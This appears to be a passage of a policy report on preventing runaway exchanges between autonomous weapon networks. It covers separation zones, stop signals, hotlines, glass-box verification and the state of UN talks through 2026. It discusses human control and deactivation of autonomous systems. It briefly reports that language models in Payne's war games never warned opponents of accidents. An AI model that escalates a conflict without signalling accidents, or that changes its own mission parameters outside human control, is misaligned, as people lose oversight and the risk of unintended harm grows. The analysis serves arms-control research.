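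Two forces can give their supervisors more time to decide by staying apart. In three minutes, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 54 kilometres, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second covers nine. If the two sides stay farther apart than a weapon can fly in that time and detect launches promptly, supervisors can check a launch before the weapon arrives. The strait is only a few kilometres wide, so patrols would have to stay well behind both coasts. Both sides have to keep their distance, because either can close the gap. Separation gives no extra time against jamming or cyberattacks, although distance weakens jamming.

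Altmann and Sauer considered a broader agreement in which the leading powers would limit or rule out encounters between swarms and put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits. They doubted that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of capability. A zone around one disputed strait would require states to give up much less capability.

Announcing exercises in advance prevents some false alarms, such as the warning that a Russian exercise set off at Ramstein. In the earlier example with n = 1.1, if exercises cause a third of all false alarms, announcing them extends the average time before a runaway from 2.8 hours to 4.2. But an attacker could use an announced exercise as cover, so a useful notice would state the area, the times and the number of aircraft, and the other side would ignore only activity that matched.

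The two sides could also agree on a signal to stop. Suppose both programs recognise a radio message that blocks all responses for ten seconds. In the test pair, activity then falls by a factor of 22,000 and takes another 50 seconds to return to its earlier level, so each message gives a minute's delay. Three messages would cover a supervisory delay of three minutes. But both forces have to obey the message, and a losing side might send it just to regroup. The agreement would need a limit on how often each side could use it, and a radio channel that neither side jams.

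A hotline between leaders, like the one that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis, has to be fast enough for the growth rate. If the two sides can tolerate tenfold growth in activity, they have this long from the first shots until their orders take effect:

T = ln(10)/p

For the test pair, with p = 0.2 per second, T is 11.5 seconds, which is too short for a telephone call. A five-minute call works only if activity doubles no faster than about every 90 seconds. Activity in the test pair would grow that slowly if each side waited about 23 seconds before every response. A hotline between people therefore has to be combined with agreed hold times, or with response ratios low enough to prevent a runaway.

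Computers could exchange messages much faster, including one that marks a launch as unintended. The language models in Payne's war games never sent their opponents a message about an accident, so designers would probably have to build this one in. The other side would still have to decide whether to believe it, since an attacker could send the same message.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Under the older agreement, the two countries notified each other and shared information to reduce misunderstandings about ships and their movements. Horowitz judges that the agreement only mildly lowered the risk of accidental conflict. It also forbade each side's ships to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other's. The new agreement would encourage states to share information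 about autonomous systems in the field and notify each other of accidents.

Sharing information would mainly reduce false alarms and help leaders after an incident. It would lower the response ratio only if the parties also agreed on how their forces behave. For example, a ban on switching on fire-control radars near the other side's patrols would have removed one of the signs that made A's network respond in the strait.

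Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, because nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. States may also hesitate to share details that reveal their capabilities or help a rival improve its AI. But they have accepted looser commitments. Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

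### Checking a number in a program

A limit on hold times or response ratios is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because an inspector can count missiles but hold times and ratios are set in software. An autonomous weapon can look identical to a remotely controlled one from outside, and Altmann and Sauer point out that the difference may be a single checkbox on a screen. They expect no state to let inspectors read its weapons software, and a state that did could change the program back within minutes of the inspection.

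Altmann and Sauer suggest checking conduct afterwards. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely records the sensor and control data passed between the weapon and its operators. If one party suspected a violation, it could ask the other to hand the encrypted records to an international body. Altmann and Sauer designed the box to show whether a human made the decisions. If it also recorded the time of every detection and launch, investigators could combine both sides' records to estimate the response ratios and delays. But they would get the records only after the exchange of fire, and a government that had broken the agreement might refuse to hand them over.

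Physical limits are easier to check in advance. If a launcher needs ten seconds to load each interceptor, no software update can make it fire faster. The parties could agree to use such launchers and limit how many each keeps near the border. Inspectors could time the loading and count the launchers, and each side could monitor the separation distance with its own radar. Such limits cap the size and speed of an exchange without requiring either side to reveal its rules. They do little about jammers and cyber weapons, which a state can strengthen without moving anything inspectors could count.

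### Where the UN talks stand

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose parties decide by consensus. In December 2025, its expert group had a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that came close to some of these limits. It provided that states should limit which types of targets a lethal autonomous weapon can engage by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. A limit on the number of engagements could work much like the launch budget that a person has to renew, but the draft gave no figures and did not specify whether the limit covers one weapon or a whole force.

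Under the draft, states should also prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during use. They should be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner" or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The draft set no maximum time for this and no limit on reaction speed.

These provisions aim mainly to protect civilians and ensure compliance with the laws of war. The ICRC, the humanitarian organisation that promotes those laws, urged states in August 2026 to keep the detailed measures on human control in the group's newer draft report. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also supported the draft's ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. An unpredictable exchange between two automated forces could arguably fall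 under this ban, but that would be hard to establish when they hit only each other's drones.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September, as a United Nations transcript of a later meeting confirms. On the last day of the talks, Türkiye stated for the record how it understood the provisions on human control. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it said that they set no new legal standard, don't require constant direct control, and allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person has approved beforehand, including for self-protection. On that reading, everything the two networks did in the strait could be permissible. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that US and Russian delegations had removed a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

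The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without setting any binding limit on speed, scale, duration or human intervention. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that any of the 128 parties can block a result.
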